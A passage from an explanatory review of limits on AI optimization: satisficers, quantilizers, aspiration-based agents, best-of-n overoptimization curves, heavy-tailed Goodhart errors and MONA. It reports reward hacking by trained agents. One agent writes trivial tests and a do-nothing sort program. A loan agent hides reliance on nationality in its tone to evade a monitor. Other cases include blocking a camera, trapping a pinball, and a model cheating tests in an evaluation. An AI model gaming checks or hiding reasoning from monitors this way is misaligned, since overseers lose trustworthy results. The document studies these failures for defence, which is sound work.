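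But the system would have to wait for each answer before requesting the next. If an answer takes five seconds, 20.5 answers in sequence take about 100 seconds, whereas a server with enough capacity can produce 40 in parallel in little more than five seconds. Jacobson and colleagues therefore limited their system to two batches. This reduced the saving to 25% when the system knew the distribution of scores and to 10.1% when it had to estimate it. Once they also penalized delay, the saving ranged from about zero, when large batches took no longer than small ones, to 28%, when delay grew in proportion to batch size. Satisficing may therefore save little in a chat product, where a customer is waiting, and far more in work that can run overnight.

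### A satisficer that plans

These savings and bounds depend on drawing options from the base distribution, so they do not cover a satisficer that builds a plan to meet its threshold, by working backwards from the goal or revising a draft until it passes. Such a planner may need hardly any extra computing to meet a higher threshold, which removes one reason not to raise it.

A planner that only has to reach a minimum score may well end up maximizing, because in a sequential task the highest-scoring plan is often easier to compute than a typical good one. A system that must score at least 80 could compute the maximizing plan, confirm that it meets the threshold and carry it out. SatisfIA, a volunteer research project led by Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, makes this objection to satisficing and replaces the minimum score with a target that an agent can miss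 by scoring too high as well as too low.

### Aspiration-based agents

SatisfIA calls such a target an aspiration. In the simplest version, the agent must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. It first computes the highest and lowest totals it could expect from every situation. At each step it picks one action that would tend to undershoot the target and another that would overshoot it, then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After seeing the result, it rescales the target to fit what is still achievable. The project proves that this method meets any achievable target if the agent's model of the world is correct.

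An agent can meet a target on average and still miss it often. In one of the project's examples, an agent can buy at most one apple a day for two days and has a target of one apple. It tosses a coin on the first day to decide whether to buy, and because its rescaled target for the second day is half an apple, it tosses again. It ends up with no apples a quarter of the time, one apple half the time and two a quarter of the time. Buying an apple on the first day and none on the second would have met the target every time.

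An agent can also meet a target on average through extreme behaviour. An agent asked to restore the pre-industrial global temperature, for example, could randomize between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. SatisfIA therefore aims for agents that choose moderate actions along the way, but simple rules for this can fail. In another example, an agent has a week to collect 14 apples and can harvest at most six a day. A rule that keeps its targets away from the extremes makes it harvest the maximum on the first two days. A rule that favours small daily changes makes it wait four days, then harvest the maximum on the last two.

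*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig et al., 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once and to ranges of acceptable values. For example, a shopping agent could aim for ten pieces of fruit in total at no more than one euro each. In experiments in small random environments with two actions per step, the number of reference plans the agent had to compute grew roughly in proportion to the number of quantities. A maximizer with a single objective needs only one such plan, so aspirations require some additional computing.

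Those experiments measured planning effort, not performance against a maximizer. The operators set the loss in score when they choose the target, because the loss is the highest achievable total minus that target. An agent that could collect 14 apples but has a target of 10 gives up 4, which doesn't matter if its owner needs only 10.

The aspiration-based method has no base distribution, so it can't provide the bound on harm that a quantilizer does. Dima and colleagues instead suggest choosing at random among adequate actions, arguing that a random action is very unlikely to be special in a harmful way. They also propose keeping the agent close to a default policy learned from people, which would work like a KL penalty. SatisfIA leaves open how to stop an agent from getting another system to maximize on its behalf.

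### Tasks with and without a natural "enough"

A threshold gives up little performance when a task has a clear point at which the result is good enough. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and a traveller who has to be in Lisbon by Friday needs only one booked seat. If every passing action earns the same score, a maximizer cannot outscore a satisficer, and searching past the first passing action gains nothing. The operators still need actions that pass honestly to be much more common than actions that pass through a loophole.

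Some qualities of a language model's answers may also have a level that is good enough. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reports this for harmlessness, using a reward model whose scores run from −36 to 0. It argues that a score above a threshold such as −12 is sufficient, and that a higher score may not make responses more acceptable to people.

Simon illustrated his idea with a house seller who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. He anticipated the objection that $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, yet a rational seller would prefer $25,000. The same objection applies to trading, where every extra dollar of profit is worth having. In a research race, a result may lose most of its value if it comes a week after a rival's instead of a week before. Many jobs reward both reaching a threshold and improving beyond it. For example, a program that passes all its tests may still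 be worth more if it runs faster.

Operators tend to raise their thresholds when every extra unit of performance earns money. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) quotes Simon's suggestion that people raise their aspirations when satisfactory options are easy to find and lower them when such options are scarce. Better models make these options easier to find. If scores are normally distributed and the base average improves by one standard deviation, a threshold that 1% of actions used to pass is now passed by about 9%, and the average number of draws needed falls from 100 to 11. An operator whose task requires only a fixed level of performance can keep this saving and the tighter bound on harm, but a trading firm has reason to raise the threshold until it is using 100 draws again. If the operator defines "good enough" as a percentile of the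 model's own output, as Kalayci and colleagues do, the threshold rises automatically with each better model.

Competition can push a threshold up even when the model has not improved. Suppose two firms draw from the same distribution, both set their thresholds at the 99th percentile, and the higher score wins. Each wins half the time. If one firm moves to the 99.5th percentile, it wins three times out of four but needs 200 draws on average instead of 100. When the other firm follows, each again wins half the time, but both now use twice as much computing and their harm bounds have doubled. Ten such rounds would multiply computing use and harm bounds by about 1,000. The firms have reason to stop only when another doubling costs more than the extra wins are worth, and cheaper computing delays that point.

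## When a tighter cap raises true value

Firms that keep raising their thresholds gain real performance only if a higher proxy score keeps bringing higher true value. The strongest case for modest caps is that it often stops doing so. If selection beyond some level lowers true value, a cap at that level sacrifices proxy score but no true value. A somewhat tighter cap should also lose little true value, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak. The argument depends on whether true value peaks, how much selection it takes to reach the peak, and whether operators can find it. Most of the measurements come from language models, although researchers have also tested quantilizers in games and on robot tasks.

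### Overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, set the pattern for later experiments. People could not judge enough outputs to trace the whole curve of true value against optimization, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They labelled pairs of outputs with it and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against a small reward model's score, the proxy, and treated the gold model's score as the true value.

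They measured the strength of optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × log d)

Here α describes how fast the gold score improves at first, and β describes how fast errors in the proxy reduce that improvement. Both depend on the method and the size of the proxy model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times its peak distance.

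The formulas also imply that a system stopped at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps 75% of the peak gain under best-of-n and 85% under reinforcement learning. If the best-of-n curve peaks at n = 1,000, best-of-10 keeps 74% of the peak gain with a harm bound 100 times lower than at the peak, and best-of-100 keeps 95% with a harm bound 10 times lower.

Overshooting the peak also seems to sacrifice little of the gain. By the same formula, best-of-n with a million candidates would still keep 78% of the peak gain, although its harm bound would be a million times the base level. The gold score measures how much a typical reader would like an answer, and the average can stay high while very rare, very bad outputs become much more common. These curves are therefore more useful as evidence about everyday quality than about catastrophe.

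Gao and colleagues also tested a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, although they warned that this result might depend on their training settings. If it holds generally, developers who drop the KL penalty, as some have in training reasoning models, lose little as long as they stop training in time.

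### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues explain mathematically why best-of-n produces such curves. They replace each output's proxy score with its percentile u, a number from 0 to 1 that gives its rank among the reference model's outputs. Best-of-n chooses an output at percentile u with density n × u^(n−1), which piles up near 1 as n grows. If v(u) is the average true value of outputs at percentile u, the average true value of best-of-n is

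V(n) = ∫ v(u) × n × u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

They distinguish four shapes that V can take as n rises. True value can improve throughout, as it does when the proxy ranks outputs correctly. It can improve and then decline, which they call reward hacking. It can decline and then improve, which they call reward grokking, or it can decline from the start. The hacking threshold is the peak of the second shape, the strongest selection that still helps. At that point the slope of V is zero, which gives the equation

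∫ v(u) × (1 + n × ln u) × u^(n−1) du = 0.

To illustrate the threshold, suppose that an output's true value equals its percentile up to the 95th, then falls in a straight line from 0.95 to zero at the top. The table compares best-of-n with a quantilizer that has the same harm bound.

| Harm bound, as a multiple of the base level | Average true value, best-of-n | Average true value, quantilizer |
|---|---|---|
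| 1 (no selection) | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| 20 | 0.58 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.19 |

The hacking threshold for best-of-n is 6 candidates, and sampling 3 already gives 83% of the gain available at that threshold. The quantilizer reaches a higher peak because it chooses evenly among the top outputs, while best-of-n favours the highest scores. Best-of-n does better beyond the peak because a quantilizer at q = 0.05 draws only from the flawed outputs, whereas 20 candidates include no flawed output 36% of the time.

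Khalaf and colleagues claim that V can turn at most once, for any bounded true value. This claim appears to be too broad. Take v(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.8u¹⁰⁰, which describes outputs that get better, then worse as loopholes become common, and finally excellent at the very top. The average true value of best-of-n is then

n/(n + 1) − n/(n + 10) + 0.8n/(n + 100).

True value rises to 0.55 at n = 4, falls to 0.40 at n = 33 and climbs again to 0.74 at n = 1,000. An operator who stopped at the first peak would miss a large real gain, as with the grid agent whose rarest program is a brilliant repair. There is only one peak if v itself changes direction only once as the percentile rises.

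Khalaf and colleagues offer an algorithm called HedgeTune for finding the threshold in practice. It needs a sample of outputs with both proxy scores and true scores, and it solves the equation above numerically. The true scores could come from a stronger language model or from a reward model that takes too much compute to run on every output. The operator has to collect these scores only once.

The same method can tune two variants of best-of-n. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(λ × proxy score). A small λ makes the choice nearly uniform, and a very large λ turns it into ordinary best-of-n. Best-of-Poisson draws a random number of candidates with a chosen average. When scores are evenly spread, it closely approximates the exact solution of the KL-penalty objective.

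In a controlled experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt and made the true score fall as the proxy score rose at the top of the range. When this reversal affected only the top 5% of responses, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-n with roughly 50 or more candidates. Plain best-of-n was already over-optimizing the proxy at that point, so using a smaller n would have recovered some of the same gain.

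Their more realistic experiment followed the method of Gao and colleagues. An established reward model, AlpacaRM, supplied the true scores. The researchers trained much smaller proxy models, with 44 million parameters, to imitate its preferences using 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some runs, a quarter of the labels were noisy. They then scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. When true reward rose and then fell as selection strengthened, all three selection methods could stop near the peak. No selection was the best setting when the proxy always conflicted with true reward.

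Operators can locate the harmful point in advance when a better judge exists, even if it is expensive, which partly answers the claim in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can. But a sample of 12,600 responses has only about a 1% chance of containing a loophole that the reference model produces once in a million attempts. HedgeTune can therefore set a cap that protects against common errors in the proxy, but protection against rare ones still depends on the harm bound.

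### Regularized best-of-n

Another approach changes the selection rule so that extra candidates do no harm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) showed that plain best-of-n is not the best possible rule for raising expected true reward. It proposed a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which averages the squared difference between 1 and the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one. Squaring the difference penalizes extreme increases in probability far more heavily than a KL penalty does. Under the resulting rule, an output's weight rises linearly with its proxy score instead of exponentially.

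Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion about plain best-of-n by measuring success with the win rate instead. This is the probability that a selected output is truly better than an ordinary output from the reference model, with a tie counting as half a win. Developers usually learn about quality from such comparisons, so a win rate may be easier to interpret than an average reward.

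They measure the proxy's error, ε, by how often it disagrees with the true ranking on random pairs of ordinary outputs. They then compare best-of-n with any competing policy. Leaving out constant factors, its shortfall in win rate is at most

n × ε × log(1/ε) + the part of the competing policy that about n/log(1/ε) samples cannot reproduce.

The first term grows with n because selecting from more candidates turns up more outputs that the proxy scores wrongly. The second shrinks with n because more candidates make rare good outputs easier to find. Sriraman and Block also prove that, in the worst case, no rule for selecting from such samples can improve on well-tuned best-of-n by more than a logarithmic factor. So for win rate, an operator who has found the right n has little to gain from a more complex rule.

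Best-of-n still overoptimizes when n is too large. Sriraman and Block therefore add a penalty that applies only to the part of an output's probability ratio above a limit M. The optimal policy under this penalty is a quantilizer with q = 1/M, which draws at random from the top 1/M of the reference distribution, ranked by proxy score. A system can approximate this by drawing N candidates and choosing at random among the best N/M, such as the best 100 of 1,000 for M = 10.

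For this rule, the shortfall is at most a constant multiple of

M × ε + 1/N + the part of the competing policy that exceeds the ratio limit M.

Extra candidates now only reduce the bound, so an operator can spend more on computing without loosening the cap. The cap, M, still needs the right setting. If the proxy misjudges 1% of ordinary pairs, the bound's first term is 10 percentage points at M = 10 and 100 points at M = 100, where the bound no longer guarantees anything. Sriraman and Block, whose paper contains proofs but no experiments, expect plain best-of-n to remain the usual method where operators don't need this protection.

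Modest caps seem to reduce performance very little when it is measured by win rate. A quantilizer's output beats an ordinary one on the proxy with probability 1 − q/2, which is 95% at q = 0.1 and 99.5% at q = 0.01. Loosening the cap from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 can therefore add at most 4.5 percentage points, however much more valuable the best outputs are. Win rates also don't measure how severe a harm is. A system that causes a disaster in 1% of its tasks loses only about one point of win rate, so a cap that is optimal by this measure may still be too loose.

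Hsu and colleagues compared the plain and regularized rules on tasks with checkable answers, including school and competition mathematics and multiple-choice science questions. They used three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, four reward models and up to 1,024 candidates. At first, more candidates improved accuracy under every rule. With plain and soft best-of-n, accuracy typically fell later while the proxy score kept rising. The χ² rule avoided this decline but tended to stop improving early, so it missed gains when the proxy was reliable.

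A cap that is too tight can therefore reduce true value, and the right setting differs between prompts. Hsu and colleagues estimate it for each prompt from the distribution of proxy scores. When many outputs score close to the maximum (what they call a heavy tail), aggressive selection gains little, so their method selects cautiously. When high scores are rare, it selects more aggressively. In their experiments, this avoided the decline and reached higher accuracy than the χ² rule. The estimate can be unreliable with fewer than 50 candidates, and the operator must still choose other settings. Using a single n or q for every task is simpler, but it will be too strict for some prompts and too loose for others.

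### Goldilocks' Law

Marklund and colleagues extend the argument from single answers to agents that act in the world. In their model, a true reward function r* assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. An environment determines how likely each policy is to produce each outcome. The agent knows the environment but has only a proxy reward function r̂, not r*.

They compare the agent with a baseline V₀, the best expected result of a policy chosen without information about either the environment or the designer's wishes. For the energy grid, V₀ is the value of running the grid as people do now. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that fully maximizes r̂ can stay above a safety threshold only if r̂ contains a huge amount of information about r*. For the grid, they suggest this could mean millions or billions of terabytes. With less information, the agent might loosen the sensor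 limits that trigger protective shutdowns, because those shutdowns cause most outages.

They assume, among other things, that the rewards of different outcomes are statistically independent, so knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about another. Human preferences violate this assumption, since people who dislike one blackout will dislike a similar one. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of outcomes that share the same reward and argue that the requirement stays very large, but leave other kinds of generalization to future work.

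Their argument for a limit then applies the KL penalty to whole policies. The reference distribution P₀ gives equal probability to every policy that achieves V₀, and a larger λ is again a looser cap. Write V(λ) for the expected true reward of this limited agent, and I(r*; r̂) for the mutual information between the two reward functions, which measures how much the proxy reveals about the designer's wishes. Goldilocks' Law states that for every information budget K > 0, there exist some λ > 0 and some proxy r̂ such that

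I(r*; r̂) ≤ K and V(λ) > V₀.

So even a tiny amount of information about the designer's wishes can be enough to improve on the baseline, if the agent applies limited pressure to a suitable proxy. The theorem's one condition is that the policies in P₀ must have some chance of differing in true value under the real environment and the designer's real wishes, since otherwise choosing among them could not help.

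At λ = 0, with no optimization pressure, the agent follows P₀ and achieves V₀. As λ starts to rise, true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance, under P₀, between the policies' proxy and true rewards. If this covariance is even slightly positive, meaning that policies with higher proxy rewards tend to have higher true rewards, the first small increase in λ raises true reward.

The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it lets the designer choose the proxy as well as λ. Suppose a designer supplies a completely accurate reward function one time in a million and a blank one the rest of the time. If the full reward function takes a finite number of bits to write down, this proxy carries a millionth of its information on average. Expected true reward then exceeds V₀ by a millionth of the gain from an accurate reward function, which is enough to satisfy the theorem. The theorem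 therefore doesn't guarantee that the gain will be useful, or that a proxy the developer already has will have a good setting of λ. If that proxy ranks the available policies backwards, the first increase in λ lowers expected true reward.

The theorem also doesn't quantify how much value the limited agent gives up. The KL penalty confines the agent to policies that have positive probability under P₀. In the cases Marklund and colleagues have in mind, all uninformed policies are about equally good, so P₀ gives every policy positive probability. If P₀ includes only some policies, no value of λ lets the agent choose one of the others, however good it is. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that limiting capabilities also limits the value an AI system can produce. They suggest that agents could instead keep learning people's preferences as they work, which would improve the proxy and might allow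 a looser cap.

### Errors with heavy tails

Everything so far assumes that a limit of the right strength prevents overoptimization. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, show that a KL penalty can fail to prevent it. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy score without improving on the reference model's true value.

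Suppose errors follow the Pareto distribution from the earlier examples, so that one output in a trillion has an error above a million. A policy gives such outputs a total probability of one in a thousand and otherwise copies the reference model. These outputs add at least 1,000 to the expected proxy score, yet the KL divergence is only about 0.02. The policy therefore scores very well even under a strong KL penalty, although true value hardly changes because 99.9% of outputs are the same as before.

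A quantilizer would not allow this, because at q = 0.01 it can make an output at most 100 times as likely as before. An output that occurred once in a trillion draws could then occur at most once in ten billion. The KL penalty has a comparable ceiling only if the proxy score is bounded. For scores between 0 and 1, that ceiling is a factor of e^λ. If scores are unbounded, developers could restore a ceiling by capping extreme scores.

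In the opposite case, where errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, Kwa and colleagues show that loosening the KL penalty can raise true value without limit. True value then has no peak, so every cap reduces how much of it can be reached. The table gives a hypothetical quantilizer's average true value in both cases, assuming that true value follows a standard normal distribution and the error is independent of it.

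| Quantile setting | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Pareto error, exponent 2, minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|
| q = 1 (no selection) | 0 | 0 |
| q = 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| q = 0.1 | 1.24 | 0.72 |
| q = 0.01 | 1.88 | 0.20 |
| q = 0.001 | 2.38 | 0.06 |

With normal errors, a cap at q = 0.2 loses more than half of the true value available at q = 0.001. With Pareto errors, the same cap raises true value about fourteenfold, because at looser settings nearly all the selected outputs were chosen for their errors. In both cases, an operator who sees only proxy scores would see performance improve steadily as the cap loosens.

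In the Pareto case, loosening the cap removes the benefit of selection but does not push true value below the base average, because the errors are independent of true value. Real loopholes may be worse, because an action with a large positive error may also do damage. For example, loosening the safety limits would improve the grid agent's score but make a blackout more likely.

To see which case applies to existing systems, Kwa and colleagues searched for the texts that open reward models score highest. The scores were consistent with light tails, so the catastrophic case remains theoretical for reward models of this kind. The researchers caution that other sources of reward could have heavier tails, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world.

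Huang and colleagues propose a χ² penalty to address this problem, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) also recommend one in *Correlated Proxies*. In the one-in-a-trillion example, the χ² divergence is about a million, while the KL divergence is 0.02. At equal weight, the χ² penalty would far outweigh the gain of 1,000. The early plateau that Hsu and colleagues observed suggests how much performance this protection can sacrifice on tasks where the proxy is accurate.

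*Take Goodhart Seriously* is less optimistic. It summarizes recent work by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, in which the outcome depends on whether the error or the true goal has the heavier tail. If the goal's tail is heavier, further optimization still helps. As the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's, optimization becomes useless and then harmful. The paper argues that harm is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves many aspects of human preferences unconstrained and errors can grow in any of them. It recommends stopping optimization early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting what the model can represent.

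That default is a judgement about future systems, and the experiments on open reward models do not support it for current ones. But those experiments covered text. An agent that can change its own tests or sensors has more ways to produce an extreme score, so the case for a safety margin is stronger for agents than for chatbots.

### When a loophole counts as success

Even after an experiment is over, how much performance a cap appears to sacrifice depends on how the evaluators score loopholes. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran into this problem in June 2026 when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It estimated the model's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success,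 but considered neither figure robust.

The two figures describe the same model but differ by a factor of about 24. Part of the reason is that a time horizon is very sensitive to the success rate when that rate changes slowly with task length. Suppose a model's success rate falls by 5 percentage points each time the tasks double in length. Reclassifying enough attempts to raise the success rate by 23 points would then multiply the horizon by about 24.

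A cap that prevented the cheating and changed nothing else would appear to reduce the model's time horizon by about 96% under the more generous scoring, but the stricter scoring would show no reduction. A developer who wanted working software would prefer the stricter scoring, since a program that cheats its tests has not done the job.

The stricter figure might understate what a capped model could do. An attempt that ends in cheating does not show whether the model could have solved the task honestly, and a model without access to the loophole might have worked on a real solution. But besides removing the cheating, a real cap would make rare honest solutions less likely, and the long tasks that determine the horizon may be the ones that need them. Rescoring old attempts cannot show which effect is larger. Evaluators would have to run the same tasks with and without the cap, and check the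 successful attempts in both conditions for use of loopholes.

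## Tests of limited agents and the case that limits cost too much

Few researchers have run such comparisons on agents, and the best-known objection to caps did not include one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, published in April 2025, argues that quantilizers and satisficers are unlikely to be cost-effective, because restricting an agent's planning and execution uniformly "would incur a significant performance cost". The paper uses "performance" to mean qualities such as speed and reasoning ability, so any gain from avoiding loopholes would count as safety and would not offset the performance loss.

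The argument depends on the limit applying uniformly. A quantilizer applies the same factor of 1/q when an agent names a variable as when it changes a safety control, so any performance lost on naming variables brings no extra safety. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) raise a related objection to the KL penalty in *MONA*, that distance from a reference model has no direct connection to how dangerous an action is or how hard it is to supervise. They add that operators would struggle to choose the right quantile and base distribution. Several of them also worked on the longer Google DeepMind paper.

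That paper is less critical of other limits. It predicts that short planning horizons will also reduce performance, but suggests a way to recover some of the loss. It recommends measuring each trade-off in conditions close to real use. The available evidence on quantilizers consists of some theorems and a few small experiments.

### When a quantilizer has the best guarantee

Carey divides true value into an explicit reward, which is the proxy score, and an implicit reward, which the agent never observes. Recordings of people doing the task serve as the agent's base distribution. Carey assumes that people do tolerably well on whatever the score omits, so their average implicit reward is at least −k. He then compares strategies by the lowest expected true value consistent with this assumption.

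If the score omits only harms, a quantilizer with the right q has the best guarantee:

average proxy score in the top fraction q − k/q.

The second term is the familiar harm bound. If the score also omits benefits worth up to c per action, the guarantee falls by a further c(1 − q)/q. This is because hidden benefits in the recordings may have offset hidden harms, and the quantilizer might keep the harms while discarding the benefits.

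The ranking changes if omitted benefits can be arbitrarily large but omitted harm cannot exceed c. People's behaviour may then look adequate only because of actions that the quantilizer discards, and every action it keeps could do the full harm c. A maximizer risks the same harm but scores higher. The best guarantee therefore comes from either full maximization or plain imitation, never from a quantilizer between the two. If omitted harms and benefits are both unlimited, only exact imitation provides any guarantee.

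In a hypothetical case, proxy scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and k = 2. The table gives the guaranteed true value of each strategy.

| What the score may omit | Imitation | Quantilizer, q = 0.2 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm of any size, no benefits | 48 | 80 | None |
| Harm up to 30, benefits of any size | 48 | 60 | 70 |
| Harm up to 60, benefits of any size | 48 | 30 | 40 |
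| Harm and benefits of any size | 48 | None | None |

In the first row, q = 0.2 is the best setting. At q = 0.01 the guarantee falls to about −100. If k were 50 or more, imitation would be best. The maximizer has no guarantee in that row because it picks one action from a continuous range, and all the harm could come from that action. Carey points out that a system that picks the single action with the best weighted sum of proxy score and closeness to human behaviour also has no guarantee, for the same reason, even though it looks like a compromise between imitation and optimization.

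The first row probably fits the energy grid agent best, though not exactly. Engineers do useful things that an outage score omits, such as documenting a repair or warning a colleague. If these benefits are worth at most 2 points per action, the quantilizer's guarantee drops from 80 to 72, still well above imitation. The second row would require a limit on the damage a bad program can do, which is hard to defend for a system that can cause blackouts.

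### Quantilizers in simulated environments

An early test, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, used a grid of tiles. Most tiles gave a reward of 0.1, and one, two or four goal tiles gave 0.9. One corrupt tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth 0. After a million steps, an ordinary learning agent was spending almost all its time on the corrupt tile. The quantilizing agent collected a similar observed reward but a much higher true reward, though its true reward varied more from run to run. The quantilizing agent's best threshold depended on the number of goal tiles, which an operator might not know.

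Carey's 2019 experiments were more demanding. He adapted three tasks from OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated environments, and gave each a proxy score that a strong optimizer could exploit.

| Task | Recordings of people | Proxy score | True reward | What the maximizer did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car: drive out of a valley | 901 | Position to the right at each step | Higher for finishing sooner | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing |
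| Hopper: move a simulated robot forward | 3,835 | Average forward lean at the ankle | Duration of the run plus distance covered | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for trapping the ball | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

Carey played all the Mountain Car games himself, split the Hopper games with a student volunteer and took the pinball games from a public dataset. For each quantilizer, he trained a neural network to imitate the recordings with the highest proxy scores. He describes using values of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but he plots results for 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, with five training runs each. He compared the quantilizers with a network that imitated all the recordings and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the proxy score.

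The quantilizers achieved a higher true reward than the maximizer in all three tasks. They clearly beat imitation only in Hopper at q = 0.01, the loosest cap Carey tested. Larger values of q brought no substantial improvement there. In Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Carey's abstract states that quantilization outperforms the baselines, which overstates these results.

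The results do not match the theory either. Only the pinball task met the conditions for the quantilizer's guarantee, because its implicit reward was never positive, yet the quantilizers did best in Hopper. This may be because forward lean was correlated with good performance in Hopper's human recordings, so selecting for it also selected better runs. Having the most data may also have helped. The top 1% in Hopper still contained about 38 recordings, compared with 9 in Mountain Car, and a network that learns from a handful of examples can lose more through poor imitation than it gains through selection.

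These experiments show that a cap can protect against a proxy that fails badly. They provide little evidence about how much a cap reduces performance when the proxy is nearly right, because Carey chose proxies that would fail. He also did not include an agent trained on the true reward, which would have shown how far the quantilizers fell short of the best achievable result. Still, the two tasks in which the quantilizers performed worse than imitation give reason for caution, because their limit was looser than imitation.

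No published work appears to test Taylor's quantilizer on a language model, and later direct tests comparable to Carey's are hard to find. The more recent posts LessWrong lists under quantilization, such as Kosoy's on quantilal policies and SatisfIA's on aspirations, mainly develop theory and alternative designs.

Experiments with related methods give mixed results. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) covers models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. The researchers replaced best-of-n with soft best-of-n and tried four degrees of softness with 75 candidates on 60 cases. No setting was best on both measures under every type of scoring error, and the researchers describe the benefit as modest.

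*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) used a different quantile threshold, where higher is stricter, to train language models of 1 and 1.5 billion parameters to write summaries. Raising the threshold kept the model to outputs that the proxy reward model scored more accurately, but raising it too far could reduce the win rate. Google DeepMind's researchers had predicted this trade-off. The best threshold depended on the model and on the quality of the proxy, so a strict limit did not always lower performance by the same amount.

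### Limiting how far an agent plans ahead

MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, limits an agent's planning horizon, not how hard it selects among actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on the sum of all the rewards that follow it. An agent can therefore learn to take an early step whose only purpose is to make a later loophole possible. Under MONA, training adjusts each step to maximize only

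immediate reward + the overseer's approval.

The approval is the overseer's estimate, before the outcome is known, of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. An agent can still learn long plans this way, but only if each step looks sensible to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that this objective gives the agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards, though the agent still has an incentive to win approval by misleading the overseer.

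The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same rewards. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. A second copy of the model graded the tests for correctness but not for coverage. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent wrote the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, it tested only an already sorted list, then submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent earned less of the measured reward but did much better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so its starting point was artificial.

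The second environment used invented loan applications. The agent first summarized an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. Nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, and the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary agent averaged more than 0.4 without alerting the monitor. It had learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a more doubtful tone and to rely on that tone when making decisions. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent averaged close to 0.4, and its performance did not depend on nationality.

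In the loan task, MONA lost as much as 60% of the maximum measured reward of 1, entirely because the agent did not use information it was supposed to ignore.

In the third environment, a small grid, the researchers varied the horizon. The agent's task was to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the run when it detected the box there. An agent that planned far enough ahead could block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for a double reward. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized a single step did the intended task. With very noisy approval, it often failed, and a somewhat longer horizon worked better, but even longer ones led to cheating. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the range of safe horizons widened. Much like q, the horizon has a useful range, and the upper end of that range depends on how complicated the easiest loophole is, which operators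 will not know in practice.

MONA does not prevent an agent from exploiting loopholes that need only one step, such as writing a program that hard-codes the expected answers. Cheating also returned when the researchers based approval on what a fixed copy of the model did with each loan summary, because the agent learned to steer that copy. The overseer has to approve steps by predicting whether they will be useful, and predicting well may take far more of the overseer's time than checking results.

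Agents trained with MONA perform worse when they miss good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably never learn it. However, if approval accurately reflects how well an expert would do after each step, the agent gets at least as much reward as that expert. If approval were based on perfect play, the agent would lose no performance.

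None of the three environments contained a good strategy that the overseer would have missed, so the experiments could not show the loss of a strategy like Move 37. Like Carey's experiments, they show the benefit of a limit but do not measure its cost on honest tasks. Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend MONA for current systems, where they consider monitoring for cheating sufficient. They make an exception when operators care strongly about one safety property, can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and do not trust their monitor to catch them all.

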